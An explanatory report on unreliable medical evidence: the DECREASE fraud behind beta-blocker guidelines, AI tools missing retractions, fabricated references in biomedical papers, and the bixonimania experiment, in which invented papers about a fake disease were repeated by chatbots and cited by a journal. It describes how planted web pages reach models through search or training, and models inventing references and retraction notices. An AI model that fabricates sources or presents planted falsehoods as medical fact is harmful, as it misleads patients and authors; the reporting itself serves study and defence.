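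In November 2011, Erasmus University reported that the DECREASE studies were unreliable and dismissed Poldermans for misconduct. *Perioperative β blockade* (Cole and Francis, 2014) summarises the findings. Hospital records showed that at least 97% of the patients in one study could not have taken part as described. For DECREASE IV, investigators found no record that anyone had prescribed the drug, and the committee that supposedly judged the outcomes did not exist. Poldermans admitted failing to obtain some patients' consent but denied fabricating results, according to Retraction Watch's *“Wide differences in the memories” prompt expression of concern for Poldermans paper* (2014).

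#### The estimate of deaths

In July 2013, a British group led by Darrel Francis pooled the nine trials left after removing the two DECREASE trials. Journal Watch's *European Heart Guidelines Based on Disgraced Research* (2013) reports that 162 of 5,264 patients who started a beta-blocker died, compared with 129 of 5,265 on a placebo. The risk of death was 27% higher with a beta-blocker (95% confidence interval 1% to 60%). Cole and Francis later gave the number of trials as 11, which includes the DECREASE trials.

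The group estimated that the guideline might be causing up to 10,000 deaths a year in the UK. It started from about 47,000 deaths a year within 30 days of the relevant operations. If every patient starts a beta-blocker and this multiplies the risk of death by 1.27, avoiding the drug would prevent 1 − 1/1.27, or 21%, of those deaths. The ends of the confidence interval give about 500 and 18,000 deaths. A bigger problem than this wide range is the assumption that every patient starts the drug because of the guideline. Nobody knows how many did, and Francis told Journal Watch that there was no reliable way to assess the true damage.

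In January 2014, Cole and Francis published a similar calculation for Europe in the European Heart Journal, the ESC's journal. BioSpace's *Medicine Or Mass Murder?* reported their figure as up to 800,000 deaths in five years. The journal took their article down less than 48 hours after publishing it, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les bêtabloquants en préopératoire font encore polémique*, and its editor explained that the article needed peer review. Cole and Francis wrote that the reviewers then advised them to remove the calculation.

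Much of the dispute concerns POISE, which accounts for 226 of the 291 deaths in the meta-analysis. In the other eight trials, 33 patients died on beta-blockers and 32 on placebo. The European Society of Cardiology's *Beta Blockers and Perioperative Care* (2014) objected that POISE patients had received very high doses immediately before surgery, whereas the society's guideline advised starting with a low dose several days ahead. Cole and Francis replied that the POISE dose was roughly conventional and had slowed the heart less than the treatment in DECREASE I. Francis also pointed out that no trial outside the DECREASE studies had tested the approach the guideline advised.

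Other specialists accepted the case against the strong recommendation but not necessarily the death toll. Sripal Bangalore, whose own 2008 meta-analysis had questioned the guidelines, called the estimate "difficult to prove", and Sanjay Kaul considered the evidence of increased mortality "not robust". The number of people who died because of the guideline is unknown. Some observational research still suggests a benefit. *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival* found fewer deaths after hip fracture surgery among people who took beta-blockers. POISE is good evidence against starting a full dose just before an operation. Starting slowly might still help, but that untested possibility is a poor basis for a class I recommendation.

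#### How long the guideline took to change

| Date | ESC position on starting beta-blockers before surgery |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Recommended for high-risk surgery or known coronary disease (class I) |
| November 2011 | No change after the Erasmus report; the ESC is "confident" that its guidelines rest on reliable data |
| August 2013 | Joint statement with American societies: not routine, decide case by case |
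| August 2014 | New guideline: doctors may consider them for some high-risk patients (class IIb) |
| 2022 | Routine use not recommended (class III) |

The first change in advice came 21 months after the Erasmus report, the new guideline nearly three years after it, and the move to class III almost 11 years after it. MDedge quotes a member of the later panel on the move to class III. A copy of the 2009 guideline in a Swiss university's archive now has the joint statement at the top but still contains the old class I table.

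The 2014 panel stated that it had excluded the DECREASE trials, but Cole and Francis checked its references and found that it had cited meta-analyses that included them. The guideline mentioned a benefit in six studies that adjusted the dose to reach a target heart rate. In four of those studies, no patient had the relevant outcome, and the other two were DECREASE I and DECREASE IV, so the benefit came from data the panel said it had excluded.

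A search for retractions would not have found DECREASE I. Erasmus investigators could not trace its patients but found no hard evidence of falsified data. The New England Journal of Medicine added an editor's note instead of retracting it, according to Knight Science Journalism's *Forbes blames N E Journal for failure to retract Dutch cardiology studies*. By February 2014, journals had retracted only one of Poldermans's papers. VITALITY counts only retracted trials, so it misses cases like this and probably understates how much unreliable evidence reviews contain.

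### What AI tools do with retracted papers

As with outdated medical advice, a model's training data may contain far more text from before a retraction than about the retraction itself. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers. The models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had no web access and identified only 18%, 16% and 12% of the papers as retracted, even though every paper had been retracted at least nine months before their training data ended.

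The models tended to identify the same retracted papers. All three identified 14, compared with an expected 0.5 if their answers had been independent, and all three missed 125. Asking a second model would therefore have added little. The models wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of nearly 49,000 answers about papers that had not been retracted. But when a model reported a retraction, its answer often included made-up reasons, and sometimes an entirely made-up retraction notice.

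Thelwall also asked the models to judge whether published articles contained clear errors in their methods. They flagged most articles in every journal tested, and one model flagged nearly all of them, so the warnings would not help a course author identify flawed papers.

AI tools that search the web can check whether a paper has been retracted, but many did not do so reliably in 2025. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, most of them medical. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and then asked whether a journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools built for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not get all five right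 for any paper.

The first two questions matter most to course authors, because someone who asks for an overview doesn't know which paper to doubt. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 of 15 cases, and SciSpace did so in 8. These figures may overstate the tools' reliability, since a tool that failed to find the paper also avoided an error. Labenbacher and colleagues reported in their preprint that the medical search tool OpenEvidence did well on overviews but answered every question correctly for only 2 of 13 papers.

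MIT Technology Review ran a similar test in June 2025, with questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to the copy of its article on beSpacific, Elicit used 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Some of the companies have since improved their retraction data. Both tests used versions from mid-2025, so today's tools may do better.

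Better search data won't help a model spot a retracted paper when the user supplies the file. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, notes that systems can miss retractions in uploaded PDFs. If a course author downloaded a paper before its retraction and now asks a model to turn it into slides, the file won't show that the paper was retracted.

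*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes that developers score AI research tools on how they handle retractions. It also estimates that a system that searches, writes and then evaluates its own output could exaggerate the literature's bias towards positive results by a factor of 2.18. Chauhan calculated this by multiplying three numbers (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2) chosen after reading related research, and nobody has measured them in a working system. The scoring proposal doesn't depend on this estimate.

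### Whether automated checks help

EndNote and Zotero, two programs that researchers use to manage references, automatically check references against the Retraction Watch database, according to Prescrire International. There seems to be no trial of whether such checks keep retracted papers out of reviews, guidelines or courses, but the VITALITY figures suggest an upper limit on how many reviews they could help. Of the 847 affected reviews, 324 (38%) came out after the first retraction among their trials, so a perfect check just before publication could have warned their authors. The other 523 came out before any of their trials had been retracted, so the same check could not have helped.

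Those reviews need continued checks after publication, and an editor or author who acts on the results. In the smaller study that Prescrire describes, most affected reviews remained uncorrected. Half of the trials in VITALITY took more than 21 months to be retracted, and a quarter took more than seven years. Some review authors now use checklists to look for signs of unreliable data before a journal has acted. Such a check might have raised doubts about DECREASE I, in which Cole and Francis found an implausibly narrow range of heart rates and a patient recorded as having minus one heart attacks.

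Automatic checks also depend on accurate records. Besançon and colleagues could not find a retraction notice for four of the 42 papers they examined, so somebody should read the notice before deleting a reference. Course providers still have good reason to run the check, provided that they repeat it, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve and a missed retraction can leave a false claim in a course for years.

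*NEJM Retracts Pivotal ADVOCATE Trial of FDA-Approved Avacopan* (RheumNow, July 2026) reported that the New England Journal of Medicine had retracted the main trial behind US approval of avacopan, a drug for a severe inflammation of the blood vessels. The academic authors had learned that, without their knowledge, others had reassessed nine patients' results after seeing which treatment each had received. A course author who checked every reference a year earlier would have found no retraction, so the course may still teach the trial's result.

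## References to studies that do not exist

A fabricated reference cites a publication that does not exist. The checks for retracted trials won't find it, because a paper that was never published can't be retracted. In May 2026, The Lancet published a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues, who had searched for such references in nearly 2.5 million medical papers. They found few, but the rate had risen more than twelvefold in about three years.

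### How the audit told fabrications from slips

The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive run by the US National Library of Medicine, and dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. They contained about 125.6 million references. Topaz's team checked only those with a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in a large database of medical papers. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), 97.1 million of the references had one.

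CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a team identified fabricated references. Software retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and scored how closely its text matched the reference. A poor match could also mean that an author had pasted the wrong number or shortened the title, so the flagged references went through several filters, one of which used a language model. The team then searched for the remaining titles in the research catalogues PubMed, Google Scholar, Crossref and OpenAlex. They counted a title found under a different identifier as a reference error and one found in none of the catalogues as a fabrication.

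A checker that wrongly flagged only one genuine reference in 10,000 would still raise about 9,700 false alarms in 97.1 million references, more than twice the number of fabrications the team reported. *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), a Chinese newspaper interview, quotes Topaz as calling false alarms the hardest technical problem. Human checks suggested that 91% of the references the system flagged as fabricated were in fact fabricated. If that rate holds for all 4,046 flagged references, about 360 are genuine.

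| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The 4,046 references appeared in 2,810 papers, of which 2,564 (91%) had only one or two. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the number of references as 4,406, apparently a misprint. In the worst case the team described, a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique, 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists.

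The audit could not establish who or what made up the references. Some may come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. One surgical journal published 11 papers in 2025 with the same two core authors and 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. Topaz's team noted that the sharp rise began in mid-2024, when papers written with chatbots would have started to appear. But they estimated that publication takes 100 to 200 days after submission, which explains only part of the roughly 18 months between ChatGPT's release and the rise. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, saw the same gap after ChatGPT's release and suggested that AI tools that gather references automatically came into use later. They also found more untraceable references in papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI help. This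 makes language models a likely main cause, even if some of the references came from paper mills, which can also use them.

### Why the references look right

An author often writes a claim and then asks a chatbot for a source. A model without a search tool predicts a likely surname, then co-authors who often appear with that name, then a journal that publishes on the subject, even if no real paper combines them all.

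Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examine a citation to a nonexistent 2022 article on single-session treatments in mental health. The person listed as first author does study such treatments and has published with both listed co-authors. The journal exists, the volume number is plausible for 2022, and the DOI, a publisher's permanent code for an article, begins the way that journal's DOIs do. An editor who checks whether the author is real and the journal is suitable will be reassured, because the model gets those parts right.

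Topaz began the audit after nearly publishing such a reference. Topaz was using a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing the risk, had checked the references. The chatbot then added a false one during revisions, which a journal editor noticed. Authors therefore need to check the reference list again after the last AI edit, even if they asked only for better wording.

How often this happens depends heavily on the model. In an experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health and fabricated nearly 20% of their 176 references. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* reports that, in answers to questions about surgery for a birth defect of the penis, DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 39 references and ChatGPT-4o 5 of 33. OpenEvidence, which searches the literature, fabricated none of 47. Gemini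 2.5 Pro fabricated none of 40, but 34 of those were general mentions of guidelines that nobody could look up.

The newest models have largely stopped inventing references, according to *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Губайловский), a Russian news report from November 2026 on a Stanford test of 20 models. Invented references may therefore become less common in new papers, but this will take time because publication is slow and some authors still use older tools, and better models won't remove the invented references already in print.

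### How copying gives a reference authority

Many authors copy references from another paper's list without opening the cited papers, as probably happened with the 1980 opioid letter. When someone copies a fabricated reference this way, two papers cite it, and Google Scholar can create an entry for it. A cautious author who searches for the title will then find that entry. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but already appear in other papers' reference lists.

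The copying can also lead researchers to undercount fabrications. When Zhao and colleagues could not match a title in their main databases, they accepted it as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. A fabricated reference would therefore be accepted as real if enough authors had copied it. Topaz's team also searched Google Scholar, so their count may omit some of the most widely copied fabrications.

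Peer review removes few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal reviews them, through to publication. They estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. The highest-impact journals had fewer fabricated references than the lowest-impact ones, but between these extremes a journal's impact made no consistent difference.

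### Why the true number is probably higher

Topaz's team left out 28.5 million references, nearly a quarter of the total, because they had no PubMed identifier. PubMed gives identifiers only to real records, so the team included a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's identifier, and many probably carry none. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article made this point and described a materials science paper with at least nine fabricated references whose DOIs led nowhere. The team also did not estimate how many fabricated references its system missed among those it checked.

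Other methods give much higher figures. For Naddaf and Quill's analysis in Nature, the company Grounded AI scored more than 4,000 publications from 2025, in all fields, and Nature's reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of them, found that the flagged references in 22 were to real publications, and could not decide on 13. That is about 1 publication in 60, compared with Topaz's 1 in 458 for the same year. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025 would have an invalid reference. This estimate is rough because the sample covered only five large publishers and the reporters checked only the 100 most suspicious publications.

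Zhao and colleagues found that before ChatGPT, a small and stable share of references matched nothing in their databases, for ordinary reasons such as misread titles. They subtracted this baseline from the later share and attributed the excess to AI, without classifying individual references. For PubMed Central, the excess had reached 0.27% of references by August 2025, or about 8,140 in that month. Topaz's team found half as many in more than three years. Subtracting the baseline removes errors that occur at a constant rate, but the excess would also include references that became harder to trace after 2022 for other reasons.

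Faulty checking can greatly inflate a count. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) put the rate at 17% in surveys of AI research. A second check, using the reference lists in the papers' source files, lowered the figure to about 0.14%. Even so, Topaz's figure is probably too low for medicine, given which references the team left out.

Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, called the findings serious but told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked "considerable details about the methods". The team had validated the system on 500 records. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it did not separate references that support a paper's conclusion from incidental ones. This objection doesn't affect the count, but it limits what the count can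 show about harm. A false reference for a drug dose could do much more damage than one for how common a disease is. Hosseini also considers AI's inaccurate use of real references a bigger problem than false ones.

### Whether to retract or correct

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of JAMA and JAMA Pediatrics, argued in a commentary on the audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They wrote that authors are responsible for the whole paper, and that retractions might make others check more carefully. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, and thinks a correction is more proportionate if there are only one or two incidental ones.

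In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) explain that most references give credit or background, but in a review article they can be the data. If a review reports that 5 of 100 articles mention a certain side effect, and none of the five exists, its authors have fabricated a finding. Under US federal rules, fabricating data is misconduct if someone does it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and Resnik and Hosseini consider it reckless to use a chatbot's references in such a review without checking them.

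Another comment on the Retraction Watch article makes a better argument for always retracting. A fabricated reference shows that the authors did not read what they cited, so readers have less reason to trust the rest of the paper. This argument is convincing when 18 of 30 references are false, but much weaker for a sound trial with one false reference in its introduction. Retracting that trial would remove good data from later meta-analyses. Judging each case separately seems better for the evidence, as long as journals actually do so.

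At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, though many may not have known about the problem. Even a public report doesn't guarantee a quick response. In January 2026, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac reported a false reference to his own work in the International Dental Journal, which corrected it in March. In November 2025, a pharmacy journal published an article criticising PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. PubPeer users soon flagged five references that did not appear to exist, including a supposed Nature article by a founder of Retraction Watch. Retraction Watch reported in *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) that the journal had not updated the article a year later.

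### Whether they have reached reviews and guidelines

Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) quotes Topaz as saying that some fabricated references already "appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care". In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz predicted that they "will end up in those guidelines". Topaz named no review or guideline in either statement, and the reported results of the audit include no count of them, so the claim about systematic reviews rests on Topaz's word.

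The closest published figure is for review articles, which had a rate 57% higher than other papers (16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000). Review articles include many informal overviews as well as systematic reviews. As Topaz pointed out, they also have longer reference lists and so more chances to contain a fabrication. The higher rate therefore does not show that any single reference in a review is less reliable.

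A fabricated study is probably less likely than a retracted trial to enter a meta-analysis. Systematic reviewers find studies by searching databases, and they need numbers to pool, which a nonexistent study lacks unless somebody, or a model extracting the data, makes them up. Fabricated studies can more easily enter introductions, informal reviews and expert statements, where an author can add a reference to support a sentence already written.

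A false claim can also reach a guideline without the made-up reference that supported it. Suppose a review article states that 2% of patients have a certain complication and cites a paper that doesn't exist. A guideline panel then repeats the 2% and cites the review article. A course author who checks every reference in the guideline will find that they all exist. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, warn that fabricated citations may distort risk estimates and clinical recommendations. To find out how often false claims reach guidelines this way, somebody would have to trace claims back through at least two sets of references.

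### Automated checks and what publishers use

A program can compare a reference list with several databases in minutes, but the free tools still wrongly flag many references. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of these tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 with problems, including wrong titles, wrong DOIs and works that nobody could trace.

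| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Genuine references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

If one of a course's 100 references were fabricated, RefChecker would, at these rates, almost certainly flag it, along with about 50 genuine ones. A course editor could check the flagged references by hand, but a publisher could not do so for thousands of manuscripts. The test was small, and two of the tools were built for computer science papers, so the rates for medical courses may differ. Many false alarms came from misread PDFs and gaps in the databases. Badalova and Mayr advise users to check every flagged reference by hand before acting on it.

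Some publishers had begun screening references by spring 2026. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, was using Grounded AI's tool on submissions to all the journals it owns. Frontiers had built its own tool, which flagged possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though not all the flagged problems were real. PLOS was still exploring its options. Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley told Nature that they check references during screening and editing, yet each had more than five publications in the sample with references that the reporters could not validate.

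Naddaf and Quill report that Grounded AI's tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers. The chief executive of the company, which sells the tool, takes this as a sign that publishers already catch a large share. Zhao and colleagues' finding that 85.3% of fabricated references remained between preprint and journal publication seems to conflict with this, but they followed only papers that journals accepted. Journals may be rejecting many of the worst manuscripts while leaving isolated false references in the papers they publish. Publishers run these checks on manuscripts, so nobody checks the references in course slides unless the course provider does.

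## An invented disease repeated by chatbots and a journal

A reference check can confirm that a paper exists, but not that its contents are true. In spring 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, posted two papers about bixonimania, a skin disease the team had invented. Chatbots soon described the disease as real, and in November a medical journal published an article that cited one of the papers.

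Osmanovic Thunström had been teaching medical and psychology students how developers build language models, and found few people knew where the training data came from. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explained that she wanted an example students could follow from a first mention online to a chatbot's answer. She knew that developers rely heavily on Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been copying web pages since 2007. She expected some filter to keep the fake papers out.

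| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 30 March 2024 | The team has started posting about bixonimania on Medium, a blogging site |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The first fake paper appears on Preprints.org |
| 6 May 2024 | The second fake paper appears there |
| 27 November 2024 | The journal Cureus publishes an article citing the second paper |
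| 30 March 2026 | Cureus retracts the article |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second paper |

### The signs that it was invented

The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes software that supposedly recognises the disease from photographs of eyelids. Its results section states that "this entire paper is made up", and its conclusion mentions the disease's "fictional nature". The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a randomised trial of blue light in "fifty made-up individuals". Both thank a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in The Simpsons, for funding their "advanced trickery". Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* translates the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, as "lying loser".

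A dermatologist would have noticed other problems. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, a range that is mostly green, yellow and red light. The second paper reports results for Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI.

The open admissions are all in the body of the papers. The first abstract states that bixonimania affects about 1 in 90,000 people and that the software is 92% accurate, and the only clue that it is fake is that the wavelengths are wrong. The second abstract also has the impossible skin types, and the paper's title ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design". Someone who skimmed the abstracts, or an AI tool that retrieved only those, would have missed the plainest warnings. Preprints.org approves papers before posting them. According to the record for the first paper, credited to the invented authors Izgubljenovic,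 Tippet and colleagues (2024), approval took ten days.

### What the chatbots answered

Chatbots first gave answers about bixonimania in April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine, which cites reporting by Nature. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. The AI search engine Perplexity also repeated the claim, according to Tangermann in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*.

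Chatbots gave some of these answers to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. These individual conversations show that chatbots could repeat the claim, but not how often they did. A viral thread later claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The newsletter AI Central traced that number to OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives in a day.

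ChatGPT was still inconsistent two years later. Tangermann reports that its answer to Nature in March 2026 described the disease as probably made up, but an answer a few days later described the disease as real.

### The Cureus article and its retraction

In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (2024), Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a teaching hospital in northern India. Patients with more severe dark circles spent more time looking at screens. In discussing this result, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light and said research into the mechanism was under way. They cited the second fake paper, giving its full title and correct web address.

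Automated checks for fabricated references would have accepted this one because the paper was online at the cited address. An editor who opened it would have found the made-up participants in the section on study design.

Cureus retracted the article 16 months after publishing it, and after Nature contacted the journal, Tangermann reports. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), attributes the retraction to "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease" and says the journal has lost confidence in the work's accuracy and provenance. It adds that the authors disagree with the decision.

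The notice does not mention AI. According to AI Central, Osmanovic Thunström's explanation is that researchers use AI tools to compile references without checking them. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, also thought the citation suggested this. It is a reasonable guess, but an author could also have found the page through an ordinary web search for blue light and dark circles, and cited it after reading only the abstract. The correct address doesn't settle the question, since a search engine or a chatbot with web access could have supplied it. The citation is good evidence that nobody read the source carefully, but it reveals little about how the authors found it.

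The retraction also removed the data on 250 real patients from the literature, although the false reference supported only one sentence. A correction might have been enough by Topaz's standard for fabricated references. But the journal's doubts went beyond that sentence, and it did not identify the other two references in its notice.

### Objections to planting false papers

The experiment involved people who had not agreed to take part, including chatbot users and readers of a preprint server. Critics had raised similar objections to earlier hoaxes. University Affairs' *Even an academic hoax needs ethics approval* argued that the people behind the fake "grievance studies" papers would have made a stronger point if they had gone through an ethics board. Discover magazine quotes the critics Ronagh and Souder, who want authors to label every spoof paper and want databases to exclude them, because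 database readers cannot tell them from real research. Osmanovic Thunström's team put its warnings inside the papers, where someone searching a database would not see them.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Ethics of Punking the Diet Research Media Complex* (2015) considers research without consent acceptable when the risks are minimal and asking permission would defeat the purpose. Its example is government-sponsored research into racial discrimination by landlords, who would behave differently if they knew about the test. A developer who knew about bixonimania could likewise have blocked the word.

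Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the team had consulted doctors and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible. Pink eyelids are a minor complaint, and the suggested remedy was two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light. But the first paper claims that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, so someone with a real infection might have bought the glasses and put off seeing a doctor.

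Reuther asked whether the papers should have stayed online. Leaving them up seems the hardest part to defend, because chatbots had repeated the claim by the end of April 2024 and the team could have withdrawn both papers that summer, before Cureus published its article. Keeping them online showed that a false paper could get past a journal's reviewers, but it also misled more people. *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), the page that replaced the second paper, now gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason for its removal.

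### Training data or live web search

A false page can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. One is through training. A crawler copies the page, a developer includes the copy in the training data, and training on it slightly shifts the model's probabilities. This usually takes months, and a word that appears on only a handful of pages may have little effect on the model. Deleting the pages after training will not undo any effect they had.

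The other is live web search. The chatbot sends a query to a search engine and writes its answer from the text of a few pages it gets back. A new page can affect answers as soon as the search engine lists it, and stops doing so once it disappears from the results. Answers about invented words are especially vulnerable because there are no genuine pages to find. Anyone who searched for "bixonimania" in April 2024 would have found little except the team's own posts.

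The timing suggests that the first answers came from live web search. Copilot and Gemini described the disease in April 2024, within weeks of the Medium posts, and developers rarely collect new text, train a model on it and release the model that quickly. At the end of April, the first paper had been online for less than a week and the second was not yet online, so the Medium posts alone may have been enough to produce these answers.

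Osmanovic Thunström emphasised Common Crawl but also mentioned that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time. Training data could explain some of the later answers, since models released in 2025 or 2026 may have been trained on pages posted in 2024. Asking those models about bixonimania with web search switched off would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### How wording affects what models accept

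Bixonimania is a single case, and its fake papers differed from ordinary web pages in many ways at once. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group and medical school in New York, tested more systematically what makes models accept false medical claims. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes one of their studies, which The Lancet Digital Health published in February 2026. The researchers added one false recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, such as advising patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. They also used health myths from the discussion site Reddit and 300 short cases written by doctors.

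In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports that the models accepted the false claims in 46.1% of tests with hospital notes and 8.9% of tests with Reddit posts when the wording was neutral, with no added argument for the claim. Dennstädt reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million queries, while Mount Sinai's summary mentions nine leading models and over a million queries.

The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% probably overstates the effect of style, because the claims were different too. People have argued about popular health myths online for years, so the training data may contain rebuttals of them. The false recommendations in the discharge notes were made up by doctors for the study, so there would be no rebuttals of those. Trusting a discharge note is also often reasonable, since most of what doctors write in one is correct.

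Another part of the study is better evidence that wording matters, because the researchers kept each false claim the same and added different kinds of faulty argument to it. Acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points on average when they added that many people supported the claim, but rose when they added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed it. Models may have learned to associate appeals to popularity with misinformation, but a false claim in a course or guideline is more likely to come with an expert's endorsement than an appeal to popularity.

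OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, accepted 10.6% of the false claims overall, whereas Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model that anyone can download, accepted more than 60%. Some models trained specifically for medicine did much worse than GPT-4o. Another medical model, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

### Whether a warning in the prompt helps

An earlier Mount Sinai study, published in Communications Medicine in August 2025, resembled the bixonimania experiment more closely. Researchers wrote fictional patient cases, each with one made-up disease, symptom or test, and gave them to leading chatbots. The chatbots often explained the made-up term confidently and in detail. Adding one line to the prompt, warning that some of the information might be inaccurate, cut the errors "nearly in half", according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical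 Misinformation, Study Finds*.

A little over half of the errors therefore remained. The warning takes almost no effort to add, so a course author might as well include it, but should still look up any unfamiliar term in the model's answer. This result doesn't show whether doctors reliably notice such errors themselves.

Both studies came out before the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. OpenAI told Nature that its technology had improved at giving safe and accurate medical information. Bixonimania is no longer a useful test, because a chatbot that calls the disease fake may have found the news coverage. Researchers would need a new invented term to test whether a chatbot can spot a false claim that nobody has exposed.

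### Whether published errors feed later models

Osmanovic Thunström believes the Cureus article made chatbots more likely to treat bixonimania as real, because they could now draw on a peer-reviewed journal. If she is right, chatbots can strengthen a false claim by repeating it, because an author may then publish it and later models may learn it from the published version or find it through search.

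The evidence supports only parts of this loop. The planted pages reached both chatbots and a journal, but nobody has established that a chatbot supplied the Cureus reference. Osmanovic Thunström reported no comparison of chatbots' answers before and after the article appeared. Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT had all repeated the claim months before the article was published. Still, the Mount Sinai finding about senior clinicians makes it plausible that a journal's authority would make chatbots more likely to repeat it.

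Any article with a false claim, or with one of the fabricated references now increasing in medical papers, could enter training data in the same way. A retraction helps only if the developer connects it to the article. Cureus issued its notice as a separate document, so a copy of the article collected before 30 March 2026 still presents bixonimania as real. Thelwall's tests showed that models seldom connect the two themselves. A developer could remove every retracted article from the training data, but that filter would have missed the Cureus article for the 16 months before its retraction.

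## Errors in AI-drafted summaries, exam questions and guidelines

A model can introduce errors when it summarises research, drafts a guideline or writes an exam question, even if every paper it works from is genuine.

### Summaries that claim more than the study

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full articles on clinical studies. It classed a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without giving any number ("parental warmth is protective"), put a study's result in the present tense, or recommended an action. A summary overgeneralised if it contained such a conclusion and the original did not.

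An invented sentence shows how little editing this takes.

| Invented sentence | What the edit removed |
|---|---|
| The drug may have lowered blood pressure in adults under 65 | Nothing yet |
| The drug may have lowered blood pressure | The population |
| The drug may lower blood pressure | The past tense |
| The drug lowers blood pressure | "May" |

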